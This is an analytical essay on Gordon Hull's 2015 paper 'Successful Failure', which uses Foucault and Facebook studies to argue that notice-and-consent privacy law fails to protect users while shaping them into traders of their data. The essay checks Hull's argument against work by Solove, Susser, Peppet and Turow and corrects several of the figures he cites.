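# Gordon Hull's "Successful Failure": Foucault, Facebook and the consent model of privacy

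## The paper and the question it asks

Gordon Hull's *Successful failure* (2015) is about why privacy law keeps relying on users' consent when that consent does so little to protect them. Hull is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. His main theoretical source is the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), and his running example is Facebook. Hull posted a draft dated 2 December 2014 on SSRN, an online repository of working papers. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the final version online on 29 May 2015.

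Hull argues that the consent model fails to protect privacy but succeeds in another way: it leads people to think of personal information as a private possession they can trade, and of themselves as consumers who trade it. Privacy scholars had mostly taken from Foucault the image of the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Hull turns instead to Foucault's later work on how people come to understand themselves. Facebook suits this purpose because its users work out who they are in front of other people, so a habit they pick up there can affect more than their data.

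In 2011 Hull and two colleagues in human–computer interaction, Heather Richter Lipford and Celine Latulipe, argued that Facebook's privacy problems came from its design. In 2015 he asked a more basic question, why anyone regards a user's acceptance of such a site's terms as privacy protection.

### Notice and consent

Under notice and consent, which American lawyers often call "notice and choice", a company tells users in a privacy policy or terms of service what it will do with their data, and treats their acceptance as permission. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University on whose work Hull draws, recounts the model's history in *Murky Consent* (2024). In the late 1990s many websites began to post privacy notices as a form of self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed the practice and used its existing power over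 deceptive trade practices against companies that broke the promises in their notices. In a 1998 report to Congress, the FTC explained that a user could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". A year later Congress wrote the model into financial law. Banks must send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing, and a customer who does nothing counts as having agreed.

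European law is stricter, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not accept silence as consent and requires a positive act, such as ticking a box. Hull wrote when the regulation was still a draft and limits his argument to the United States, though he suspects in a footnote that Europe has some of the same problems. Solove later reached a similar view of the final law. He thinks that express consent is better than the American kind, but that people still cannot judge what they are agreeing to and that requests from thousands of organisations wear them out.

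Notice and consent is the most common form of privacy self-management, a name Solove (2012) coined in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. In this model, the law gives people rights over their data and leaves each of them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. Reading policies, opting out and adjusting settings are all part of it. The *Harvard Law Review* published the article in 2013, and a Spanish version appeared the same year as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013). Solove explains there that self-management is meant to be neutral on whether a given use of data is good or bad, and depends only on whether the person agreed to it.

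Hull and Solove trace the model to different origins. Hull treats it as the current version of a philosophical idea, that privacy is control over personal information, which he finds in Alan Westin's work of the 1960s and a 1968 essay by Charles Fried. He adds that early versions of the theory also drew on sociology and on privacy's role in forming groups, but that these elements faded. Solove starts with a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which was worried about computerised records. The report proposed a set of Fair Information Practices, including a right to know about record systems and a right to prevent one's data from being used for new purposes without consent. These principles shaped later American statutes and international guidelines. Hardly any version of them specifies which data an organisation may collect, so they allow almost any practice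 if people are notified and agree.

Solove, one of the best-known critics of privacy self-management, still calls it "a necessary component of any regulatory regime", but thinks lawmakers have relied on it for more than it can do. Some of the problems come from how people make decisions. Others would remain even if people were perfectly rational, because too many companies hold data and because harm often comes from combining pieces of it much later.

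The law could instead decide which uses of data to allow, whatever the individual says, but Solove objects that the right decision is often unclear. He imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to publish her medical history. Writing about it relieves her and helps other sufferers, and she accepts that an employer may read it one day. A rule that stopped her would restrict her freedom in the name of her autonomy. Some people also like targeted advertising, and income from data pays for services that cost users no money. The law already lets adults take risks such as smoking and mining coal. Consent to data collection often means little, yet overriding it leaves people with even less choice. Solove calls this the consent dilemma. He also credits the consent model with a benefit unrelated to users. To write a privacy notice, a company must find out what it does with its data, and the privacy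 officers it appoints influence how it designs products.

Solove's remedies therefore keep consent but rely on it less. In 2013 he recommended that the law accept that people can manage their privacy only selectively, pay more attention to what happens to data after collection, and adopt more substantive rules. By 2024 he had gone further, proposing that most privacy consent give a company only a weak and limited licence, subject to duties such as loyalty to the user.

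Hull wants to explain a habit that Solove complains about in his article. When self-management shows signs of failure, Solove writes, legislators and academics typically call for more and better self-management. In 2012 the FTC and the White House, both dissatisfied with the existing rules, each issued a new privacy framework centered on the individual's choices.

### The privacy paradox and Hull's two questions

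People say they value their privacy and then give up personal information for very little. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces the name "privacy paradox" for this gap to the title of a 2007 article, although researchers had noticed the gap several years earlier. In one experiment he describes, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch had people in Germany buy a DVD from one of two shops. Both shops asked for a name, a postal address and an email address. One also asked for the buyer's year of birth and favourite colour. The other charged a euro less and asked for a full date of birth and monthly income. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, though 95% of them had said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

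When what people say conflicts with what they do, economists standardly turn to the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from 1938. The theory infers preferences from choices. If a shopper takes A when she could have had B, she prefers A. Applied to privacy, the theory suggests that people care little about it, whatever they say in surveys, and that strict rules would give them protection they would not pay for. Solove quotes several defenders of this argument. Law professor James Cooper, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in 2017, found consumers "largely comfortable with the tradeoffs they make in their digital lives" and urged the FTC to hold back. Law professor Omri Ben-Shahar concluded that the market for personal data had no failure that needed regulation.

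Accepting a site's terms is limited evidence of how much a user values her privacy. If she is rational, her choice shows that *v* > *c*, where *v* is what access to the site is worth to her and *c* is the cost she expects from disclosure. This makes *v* an upper limit on *c* but doesn't show how far below it *c* lies. When access is worth a great deal, the limit is high, so a student whose friends arrange everything on Facebook may care intensely about her privacy and still join. The German experiment sets a much lower limit of one euro, but only for giving a few extra details to one shop, given the risk the buyers saw at that moment.

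Solove argues that the studies record decisions about risk in particular settings, while surveys record how much people value privacy in general, so the two can differ without contradiction. The measured price also depends heavily on what people are asked. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up, and there is no more reason to treat one figure as the true value than the other.

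Hull also objects that nothing could count against the theory of revealed preference. Under the theory, a user who shares eagerly and one who gives in after struggling with the settings both got what they preferred. He also cites research by Alice Marwick and danah boyd, which found that teenagers care about privacy and work hard at it. If that is right, there is little point in asking why people do not care, so Hull asks two other questions instead.

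Hull first asks why the notice-and-consent model describes so poorly what people do about their privacy. A consent page offers one user a take-it-or-leave-it deal with one company. Much of what people worry about is which friends, parents or employers will see a given post. Teenagers, for example, write messages that their friends read one way and their parents another. An observer who counts accepted terms of service will miss all of this and may well conclude that people are indifferent to privacy, so part of the privacy paradox could come from measuring the wrong behavior.

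Hull also asks why, given how completely the model fails, people still treat it as an adequate account of what privacy is and how the law should protect it. He spends most of the paper working towards an answer.

### The argument in outline

Hull's argument has four premises:

1. Notice and consent underprotects the individuals who rely on it, even by the economic standards of its own defenders.
2. Privacy is also valuable to society as a whole. A model of individual trades hides that value and undermines it.
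3. Notice and consent nevertheless dominates privacy law and policy.
4. Its persistence makes sense once one sees it as a technique of power, Foucault's term for a practice that steers conduct by shaping what people can do and how they see themselves. Repeated acts of consent help to form neoliberal subjects, people who treat all of life as investment and risk to manage individually, and who take the blame when it goes badly.

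The last step is an inference to an explanation, and there are rival explanations. Someone could accept that consent fails, that privacy has social value and that the model survives anyway, but attribute its survival to the money companies make from it. Solove's consent dilemma suggests that lawmakers may instead keep consent because every alternative looks paternalistic to them. Hull does not discuss this second explanation, and his own has to account for something that this one does not.

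Hull also states his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In the introduction he writes that the failure to protect privacy is "only half the story", which leaves room for regulators who sincerely meant to protect people but did a poor job. In the abstract he writes that self-management "isn't about protecting people's privacy". The weaker claim is enough for the paradox in the title, and the stronger one is harder to defend, since the FTC did pursue companies that broke their promises, and Solove thinks the duty to write notices made some companies more careful.

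Hull describes the first stage of the argument as an immanent critique, which judges a theory by its own standards. He applies it to the economic defence of self-management, which assumes that people make rational choices about privacy and that those choices reveal what they prefer. Hull thinks both assumptions are false, and he argues that anyone could have predicted the model's problems by using the same economic tools that its advocates use to defend it. One such tool is information asymmetry, where one party to a deal, here the company, knows far more about it than the other.

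It makes sense for Hull to begin with an immanent critique, because an economist can't reject it by saying he doesn't share Hull's values, as he could if Hull had started from human dignity or Foucault. It also makes the puzzle about authority harder to dismiss. If ordinary economics predicts that consent will underprotect people, policymakers who think in economic terms can hardly claim that the failure surprised them.

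Hull believes that the standard itself is wrong, but the method cannot show this. He criticises self-management in the vocabulary of costs, benefits and preferences, and later argues that this vocabulary is part of the problem. In his conclusion, he writes that better controls for users will not be enough while people still accept the claim that privacy is "a matter of individual control of information".

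## Why consent fails to protect privacy

Hull expects privacy self-management to underprotect people for three reasons. Users do not know what they are agreeing to, they have trouble carrying out their choices, and many would lose too much by refusing. Most of his evidence comes from studies of Facebook published between 2005 and 2014. The site has changed since then, so the numbers describe only that period. Some of them also support weaker conclusions than Hull draws.

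### What users cannot know

A user who weighs costs and benefits needs some idea of the costs. Companies have good reason to keep their policies vague, and they sell data to third parties whose policies the user never sees. Hull thinks that even a perfectly clear policy would leave her guessing, because the company itself may not know what it will later learn from her data. He borrows an argument from the law professor Katherine Strandburg. If *D* is everything that others already hold about a user and *d* is the item she is about to disclose, the cost of disclosing it is

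*E*(harm | *D* and *d*) − *E*(harm | *D*),

the expected harm with the new item minus the expected harm without it. The user does not know *D* and cannot list the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities. The retailer Canadian Tire, for instance, studied its credit card customers and discovered that people who bought felt pads for their furniture were good credit risks. Nobody buys felt pads to tell a lender that she is reliable.

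Hull's main example is the cartoon brand Hello Kitty. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had let a Facebook application collect their profiles, psychological test scores and Likes. It used patterns in their Likes to predict each trait, and tested the predictions on volunteers whose data had been left out when fitting the model. People who liked Hello Kitty tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Hull finds it hard to see how a user who likes the brand on Facebook has consented to reveal possible emotional instability, when she could not have known that the two were linked.

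The Hello Kitty result is a group average, so it is a weak basis for judging any one fan. Even with all of a person's Likes, the correlation between predicted and measured emotional stability was at most 0.30, so the prediction accounted for about 9% of the variation between people. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found a similar correlation of 0.33 between digital traces and neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability.

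Hull also reports that the model predicted race with 95% accuracy and correctly classified 88% of men by sexual orientation. Both figures actually measure how often the model can tell apart two people picked at random, one from each group. Given a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Kosinski and colleagues define the measure this way, but they also write of "cases" correctly classified, so Hull's reading is understandable. This measure can differ greatly from the share of people classified correctly when one group is small. Only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right about 95.7% of them. Suppose someone used the model to flag gay men and set it to catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of straight men, which is roughly what a score of 88% allows. Among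 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

Hull's argument still holds after the correction, since it requires only that users cannot foresee what others will infer about them. A false inference can do as much damage as a true one, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life. Users also cannot protect themselves by keeping quiet about the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users classed as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on popular Likes such as Britney Spears. The researchers still conclude by hoping that companies will give users "transparency and control over their information", the remedy that Hull thinks cannot work.

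Facebook's emotional contagion experiment raised the question of how much a user's acceptance of a policy can cover. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the posts containing positive or negative words from users' News Feeds. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Hull writes that Facebook manipulated the feeds of "millions of users", but the number was 689,003. He may have been thinking of the three million posts the researchers analysed.

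The smaller number does not affect the question of consent. Kramer and his colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, replied in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research. But he was concerned that its practices might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

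### Choices that are hard to carry out

Some users know whom they want to see a photo but still show it to the wrong people. In *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011) recruited 200 American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. The researchers used an application to read the settings of everything the users had uploaded, then showed each user up to ten of their own photos and asked who they wanted to be able to see each one. The actual setting matched the desired one for 37% of 907 randomly chosen photos. Of the 575 mismatches, 443 exposed the photo to more people than its owner wanted.

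Hull misreports these results in two ways. He writes that a third of users had left their settings at the default and that nearly two thirds had settings different from what they thought. Both figures are percentages of content, not of users. Of 116,553 items, 36% still had the default setting, which made them visible to all 750 million people on Facebook. The survey also asked which settings users wanted, not which settings they thought they had.

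Bad defaults explain only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that even when people had changed the settings on their photos, only 39% of those settings were right, though the mistakes were more evenly divided between showing too much and showing too little. A stricter default would probably have prevented much of the overexposure without making people's settings accurate.

*A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, by Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin of Columbia University, compared what 65 students wanted to share with what their profiles revealed. In late 2010, each student marked which of twelve topics, such as alcohol and religion, they wanted to show to or hide from each of four audiences, ranging from friends to strangers. An application then searched all the text on their profiles for posts on each topic, used test accounts to see who could read them,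 and asked the students to confirm each apparent mistake. All 65 confirmed at least one. Hull reports that 93.8% had revealed something they wanted hidden and 84.6% had hidden something they wanted to share. Yet 95% had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

The students had answered advertisements on one campus, and a single misplaced post was enough to count someone among the 93.8%. The average of 18 mistakes per student is more informative. But a defender of revealed preference could point out that the students planned to do nothing about 76% of their mistakes. Many may have been trivial, or fixing them may have been too much trouble, and we cannot tell which from the study. The students were more willing to act when they had revealed too much, and planned to fix 30% of those mistakes.

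A user who wants to choose well among websites also has to read their policies. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated in 2008 how long this would take if every American internet user read the policy of each site once a year. Their formula is

*T* = *p* × *R* × *n*,

where *p* is the number of users, *R* the time it takes to read one policy and *n* the number of sites each user visits in a year. They took the policies of the 75 most popular websites, assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and arrived at about ten minutes per policy. They also timed 212 people online to see how long skimming took. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they estimated that an average American visited 1,462 sites a year, which gives about 244 hours per person. To put a price on the time, they valued an hour at home at a quarter of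 the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage. The national total came to $781 billion a year.

The figure of 244 hours a year is an estimate of how long reading privacy policies would take, and nobody has observed people doing it. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, recounts that when McDonald, then a graduate student, first asked what would happen if everyone read them all, Cranor told her not to be ridiculous. The estimate also depends heavily on its inputs. At McDonald and Cranor's lower bound of 119 sites a year, and ten minutes per site, reading would take only about 20 hours. The dollar figure values an hour at work eight times as highly as an hour at home. But even 20 hours is a lot to spend on documents that companies can change at will, and it excludes the time users would need to compare policies across sites before competition could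 improve the terms.

The burden of reading privacy policies fits Hull's immanent critique better than his other evidence does. Ordinary economics predicts that a user will skip a policy if reading it takes more effort than she expects it to be worth.

More recently, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) described the same difficulty in *From Clicks to Consensus*, which reviews studies of the consent notices that now appear on most websites. Very few users pay close attention to these notices, and constant requests make people less and less sensitive to them, an effect known as consent fatigue. Some companies also design their notices to trick users into agreeing. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues also identify a problem that the older Facebook studies did not examine. Consent notices mostly cover web tracking, so they do little about data that a company has already collected and later reuses for a new purpose,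 such as training generative AI.

### The price of refusing

A user might fully understand the terms and still have no acceptable way to refuse them. Hull holds that a choice is not really free when refusing would burden someone more than they can reasonably bear. His evidence dates from 2007 to 2012 and mostly concerns American college students, for whom Facebook was a main way of keeping up friendships and arranging to meet. He also cites a study of Iraqi civilians who used it to stay in touch with relatives when leaving the house was too dangerous, including during Ramadan.

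An economist could answer that Facebook is hard to give up because it is valuable, and that a good product does not coerce its buyers. But much of the value comes from the user's friends being there, so the company can worsen its terms without losing her. She will keep accepting them as long as access is worth more to her than the privacy she expects to lose, so her acceptance does not show that the terms are fair. Still, Hull's appeal to what a person can *reasonably* bear relies on a moral standard that economics does not supply, so an economist can reject this part of the critique more easily than the parts about information and effort.

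Withholding a fact does not always keep it private. Hull cites an early study in which the share of a man's Facebook friends who identified as gay strongly predicted his orientation, even if he had not disclosed it. A site that has a user's name and zip code can also often buy the details the user declined to give.

### What privacy does for other people

A deal between one user and one company can affect people who took no part in it. Privacy has positive externalities, meaning that when one person protects it, others benefit too. Suppose a disclosure brings a user a benefit *b*, a loss of privacy *c* and harm to other people *s*. She will make it whenever *b* > *c*, even when *b* < *c* + *s* and society as a whole loses. Kröger, Lutz and Ullrich's *The Myth of Individual Control* (2021) makes this one of its main objections to self-management, and concludes that no improvement in ease of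 use can fix it.

Hull takes several examples of these benefits from other scholars. Anita Allen points out that nearly everyone needs a doctor, lawyer or accountant at some time. Unless the law enforces confidentiality, these professions cannot do their work properly, and public health and the system of contracts suffer. Privacy also protects free association. In a landmark case, the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. Julie Cohen argues that people need privacy to develop the independence and critical thinking that civic life depends on. She thinks innovation needs it too, though Hull notes that other scholars dispute this. In a footnote, he cites Jeffrey Reiman's point that people need privacy to become people who can rationally decide to trade it away. If so, self-management depends on privacy that people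 may lose through the trades they make.

These examples give good reason to think privacy has social value, but they do not show that individual consent destroys it. Alabama wanted to compel disclosure, and medical confidentiality has survived even though patients may waive it. Hull relies on unraveling to support the claim that voluntary trades undermine privacy for everyone.

### Unraveling

In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) describes how disclosure can spread even among people who have full control over their information. Hull illustrates this with Progressive, an insurer that offered a discount to drivers who let it monitor them. The best drivers have the most to gain, so they sign up first. Those who are nearly as good then sign up to avoid looking like the rest. Eventually even bad drivers join, because refusing makes them look worse.

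In an invented example, five drivers have expected costs of $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. If a driver discloses her expected cost, the insurer charges her that amount. It charges each driver who stays silent the average expected cost of the silent group.

| Round | Silent drivers (by cost) | Price of silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200, $400, $600, $800, $1,000 | $600 | $200 and $400 |
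| 2 | $600, $800, $1,000 | $800 | $600 |
| 3 | $800, $1,000 | $900 | $800 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | no one |

By the fourth round, the worst driver pays $1,000 whether she discloses or not, because her risk can be inferred from her silence, even though she never agreed to reveal it. The abstract of *Unraveling Privacy* describes this process as turning disclosure "from a consensual to a more coerced decision".

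The example does not fit Hull's description of the problem as "a classical prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but when all defect, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the $800 driver would lose by disclosing in the first round, when she pays only $600 if she stays silent. The two safest drivers also end up better off than when everyone was silent, saving $400 and $200. The $600 driver pays the same, and the two riskiest pay $200 and $400 more. The insurer collects $3,000 either way. Some people would call the new prices fairer, since careful drivers no longer subsidise careless ones.

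Unraveling can also stop partway. If each driver values the privacy lost to monitoring at $150, the $800 driver stays silent in the third round, because disclosing would cost her $950 in total, while staying silent would cost $900.

Hull's comparison works better once the example includes privacy's social value. We can drop the $150 and assume instead that each disclosure does $110 of harm to each of the other four drivers, perhaps by making surveillance seem normal. The drivers ignore the harm to others, so the rounds go as before. By the end, if the worst driver also counts as exposed, each has suffered $440 of harm from the others. Even the safest driver, who saved $400 on her premium, is $40 worse off than if everyone had stayed silent. This is still not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because disclosing was not the best move for every driver from the start, but individually sensible choices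 have left everyone worse off. If the harm were $90, the safest driver would have come out ahead. Hull's second premise, that individual trades undermine privacy's value to society, therefore depends on how large that value is, which he admits is hard to quantify.

If the harm is collective, people could also make the decision collectively. Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, randomly chosen groups that would hear from different sides and decide on data collection for the wider population. They cite an experiment in which participants who negotiated over shared privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes. Agreeing on terms for a whole population would be much harder, but the result suggests people can settle privacy questions together.

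### Notice without consent

In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2019) accepts nearly all of this criticism but still defends notice. He cites Hull among the critics and agrees that accepting a policy "reflects resignation not deliberation". He objects that the critics value notice only as a means to informed consent, and so see no use for it when consent fails. Informed consent requires a very high level of understanding, because the person gives up rights and takes responsibility for what follows, but people can make good use of a notice while understanding much less.

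Susser asks what notices could do if the law already banned the most harmful practices. A person who learned that her cloud storage service sent documents to other companies could ask why, or store them elsewhere. A political activist could find out where she needs to hide or falsify her data. Someone whose welfare benefits depend on an automated decision could learn about the decision and challenge it. Notices also help people who never read them, since regulators and advocacy groups have the expertise to study them and act on users' behalf. Susser agrees with Solove that writing notices can improve companies, and adds that many financial institutions changed some practices after drafting the notices required by the 1999 law.

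If notices did not have to secure legally valid consent, they could also be much shorter. Susser suggests standard labels like those on food, or sounds and other signals built into a product. Such labels would avoid much of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor calculated.

Susser's argument refines Hull's first premise, that notice and consent underprotects the people who rely on it. The premise still holds for the model as a whole, but Susser attributes the failure to consent, which gives lawmakers a reason to keep the notices. He acknowledges that keeping them without strong rules behind them could give companies cover for what they already do, because some users take the mere existence of a privacy policy as a sign that a site protects them.

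## How a failed protection could succeed in shaping people

Hull draws on three of Foucault's late works to explain how requests for consent could shape the people who receive them. They are the essay "The Subject and Power", the lectures published as *The Birth of Biopolitics*, and *The Use of Pleasure*, a study of sexual ethics in ancient Greece.

### Power over people who are free

Subjectification is Foucault's term for how practices and institutions make people into subjects with a particular understanding of themselves. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) points out that "subject" has two meanings. Someone can be subject to another person's control, and she can be tied to an identity by what she believes about herself. A psychiatric diagnosis can make someone a subject in both senses, since it gives a doctor authority over her and gives her a way to describe herself.

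Foucault distinguishes power from violence, which acts on a body. Power acts on what people do, by making some actions easier or more attractive and others harder. Power in this sense requires people who could act otherwise, so a slave in chains is only under physical constraint. Foucault adds that a relationship of power may rest on consent without being an agreement by nature. If he is right, a user who freely clicks "accept" may still be under the power of whoever arranged her options. Hull calls notice and consent a technique of power because he thinks it steers conduct in this way.

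Hull draws on *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault's lectures of 1978–79, to describe the kind of person the consent model produces. Foucault discussed American economists such as Gary Becker, who analysed marriage, crime and education in terms of costs and benefits. In their theory, skills and health are capital, and each person is an "entrepreneur of himself" who invests in them and bears the losses. Foucault contrasted this figure with the economic man of older liberal theory, who was a partner in exchange. Hull uses both figures without distinguishing them. A user who gives up data for access to a site is making an exchange, as the older economic man would. Hull's anxious user, who monitors everything she posts so that she will not be fired, is managing an asset and is much closer to Foucault's entrepreneur.

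In *The Use of Pleasure*, Foucault examines how people turn themselves into moral subjects, using marital fidelity as an example. Husbands who obey the same rule can differ in whether they work on their actions or their desires, in whether they are faithful because their community expects it or because they want to set an example, in the exercises they practise, and in the kind of men they hope to become. Hull quotes Foucault on all of these except the exercises, although Facebook users have plenty of them, such as adjusting settings and checking what friends have posted.

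Many scholars think that Foucault's late work on Greek ethics does not fit with his earlier work on government, and Hull says in a footnote that he will "assert but not defend" the link. The Greek men Foucault described also belonged to a free elite and took up their disciplines deliberately, whereas a user ticks a box to reach a website. Someone could therefore accept Foucault's account of the Greeks and still deny that ticking the box is the same kind of exercise. However, Hull could make his argument without the Greeks, because "The Subject and Power" already connects government with self-understanding through the word "conduct", which means both leading others and behaving oneself.

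The law professor Julie Cohen provides the last part of the theory. In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), she argues that culture and relationships form people from birth. On her view, privacy law is wrong to assume, as it usually does, a person who could choose for herself before anyone watched or influenced her. Hull takes the same point from her 2012 book and applies it to revealed preference. If Facebook helps form what its users want, their choices on Facebook are poor evidence that it suits them. But Cohen also says that this influence constrains people without rigidly determining them, and that they find playful ways around it. Hull describes the influence more strongly, writing that the information environment "very carefully molds" the subjects who can emerge in it.

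### From a click to a norm

Hull does not number the steps by which consent changes people, but they can be put in order:

1. A site repeatedly asks a user to choose between more privacy and less. She accepts its terms and often agrees to share her friends' information along with her own.
2. Everything around the choice favours less privacy. Facebook's defaults are open, and a default suggests what a reasonable user would prefer. Disclosure also helps people become popular. Hull cites a study of Canadian students by Christofides, Muise and Desmarais, who concluded that the most popular people are those whose online identities others do most to build.
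3. Choosing less privacy becomes a habit, and users come to think that less privacy is what normal people want.
4. The habit becomes a norm. People take their cues from those around them, so fewer of them protect themselves.
5. Companies and policymakers treat all these clicks as preferences. Privacy begins to look like an outdated obstacle to innovation, and the question of who profits from the data drops out of sight.

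Hull supports the first two steps much better than the third. He offers no survey that follows users over time, and no comparison between people who see many consent requests and those who see few. The Canadian study is about disclosure to friends, not the disclosure to a company that terms of service cover. Hull himself cites research in which users guarded their privacy from one another but seemed less concerned about Facebook. Research on consent fatigue suggests that constant requests make users pay less attention, so someone could click through thousands of notices without forming any view about trading her data.

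Hull's mechanism would make the consent model succeed in two ways, which he does not separate. It could change how users see themselves, and it could give policymakers a story in which the market for personal data works well. Policymakers could accept that story even if users' views of themselves never changed, because a company's records look the same whether a user clicked "agree" eagerly or in despair.

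### The trouble with nudging

Behavioural economists study how real decisions depart from the rational model, so their work might seem to support Hull's argument. They describe hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give distant harms too little weight compared with nearer ones. This could explain why someone accepts a small benefit today despite a serious risk years from now.

Hull thinks this kind of explanation makes the problem worse. Calling the decision a deviation keeps economic rationality as the correct standard and blames the user's handling of risk. The natural remedy is then to nudge her by arranging her options so that she chooses better, but websites that want more disclosure can use the same techniques. Following John McMahon, a critic of behavioural economics, Hull concludes that such explanations turn a political problem into a matter of individual error.

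Hull's objection applies more to the theory behind a nudge than to the nudge itself. If Facebook adopted a stricter default on an economist's advice, users would benefit without needing to know who recommended it or why. Hull concedes in a footnote that nudges can protect privacy, but says they entrench the economic view when people justify them in the therapeutic terms of behavioural economics. Policymakers hear those justifications far more often than users do.

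### Do users resist?

Many users do not seem to have accepted that less privacy is normal. Teenagers delete their Facebook accounts when certain people are likely to be looking and restore them later. College students untag themselves from photos after a night out, and some users rely on cryptic messages rather than the site's privacy settings. Others delete cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise them, and advertisers have responded by hiding cookies in Flash videos. Facebook also withdrew its Beacon feature, which showed people's friends what they had bought on other websites, after users protested together.

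Hull suggests that the privacy paradox is "a besieged form of resistance". On this reading, people who say they value privacy and then give it up are objecting to a role they cannot easily refuse. He takes the approach from Foucault, who recommended studying power through the struggles against it and thought the task today may be "to refuse what we are". Hull adds that consent pages leave little room for resistance because they only let people share or not share. This describes terms of service well, but not Facebook's settings, which Hull elsewhere criticises for being so complicated.

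Hull's appeal to resistance is open to the same objection he makes to revealed preference. If eager sharing shows that consent has shaped people, and reluctance shows that they are resisting it, then nothing people do could count against his theory either.

Part of the answer is Foucault's view that power acts only on people who could refuse, which means we should expect some resistance wherever there is power. But widespread resistance still counts against the claim that users have come to see privacy as something to trade, and how much it counts depends on what they do. A student who untags photos to protect her job prospects fits the claim, because she is managing her reputation as an asset, as an entrepreneur of herself would. The protest against Beacon is harder to reconcile with it, because users acted together against the company. So is the anger over the emotional contagion experiment,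 since Facebook could point to a policy that its users had accepted, although customers also get angry about bad deals.

### Resignation

People might also click "accept" because they have given up. Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this idea in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) with a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet. The sample was nationally representative after weighting, though only about 10% of the people contacted took part.

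The interviewers first asked about three trades. Of those surveyed, 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71% disagreed that free Wi-Fi makes it fair for a store to monitor what they do online while they are there. A smaller majority, 55%, objected to a store using their information to build a picture of them and improve its service. About 4% accepted all three trades, and 21% were favourable on average. The wording of the discount question probably raised disagreement, since a person could reject secret collection but accept a trade that a company had told her about.

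Turow and colleagues classified 58% of respondents as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. Asked about a hypothetical supermarket that offered discounts in exchange for data on all their grocery purchases, 43% said they would accept. Acceptance fell to 33% if the store would infer whether they tended to buy low-fat food, and to 19% if it would infer their race or ethnicity.

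Among those who took the original offer, 57% were resigned and only 32% were tradeoff supporters on the broader measure. The researchers concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to do so while resigned than because they have weighed costs and benefits. But resigned people were just as common in the whole sample. The published percentages allow a rough calculation of how many people in each group accepted:

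| Group | Share of whole sample | Share of those who accepted | Share of the group that accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 57% | 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Tradeoff supporters | 21% | 32% | 66% |
| Everyone else | 79% | 68% | 37% |

Turow and colleagues acknowledge that resigned people were no more likely than others to accept the various supermarket offers. Acceptance had a correlation of −0.01 with resignation, compared with 0.56 with support for tradeoffs. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people hand over data without thinking the exchange is fair, but it does little to show that they do so because they are resigned.

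These results are a problem for Hull's argument. If years of clicking had taught Americans to see privacy as a good they can trade, we would expect more than 21% of them to approve of common trades. Also, 58% believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission, so accepting a policy was unlikely to teach them that they were selling their data. Still, a single survey cannot show whether support for such trades was rising.

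Hull's argument fits better with the finding that 84% of respondents said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, since individual control is the idea of privacy he wants to displace. People may have absorbed the idea that privacy means control without accepting that it has a price. But they could have learned this somewhere other than a consent page, and someone who thought privacy mattered to society as a whole might also want that control.

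Turow and colleagues cite the 2014 draft of Hull's paper and count him among the scholars who attribute disclosure to users' lack of knowledge. They offer resignation as an alternative explanation, and found that people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Hull's view is closer to theirs than they suggest, since he writes in the published paper that users "appear to have given up" on protecting themselves from Facebook.

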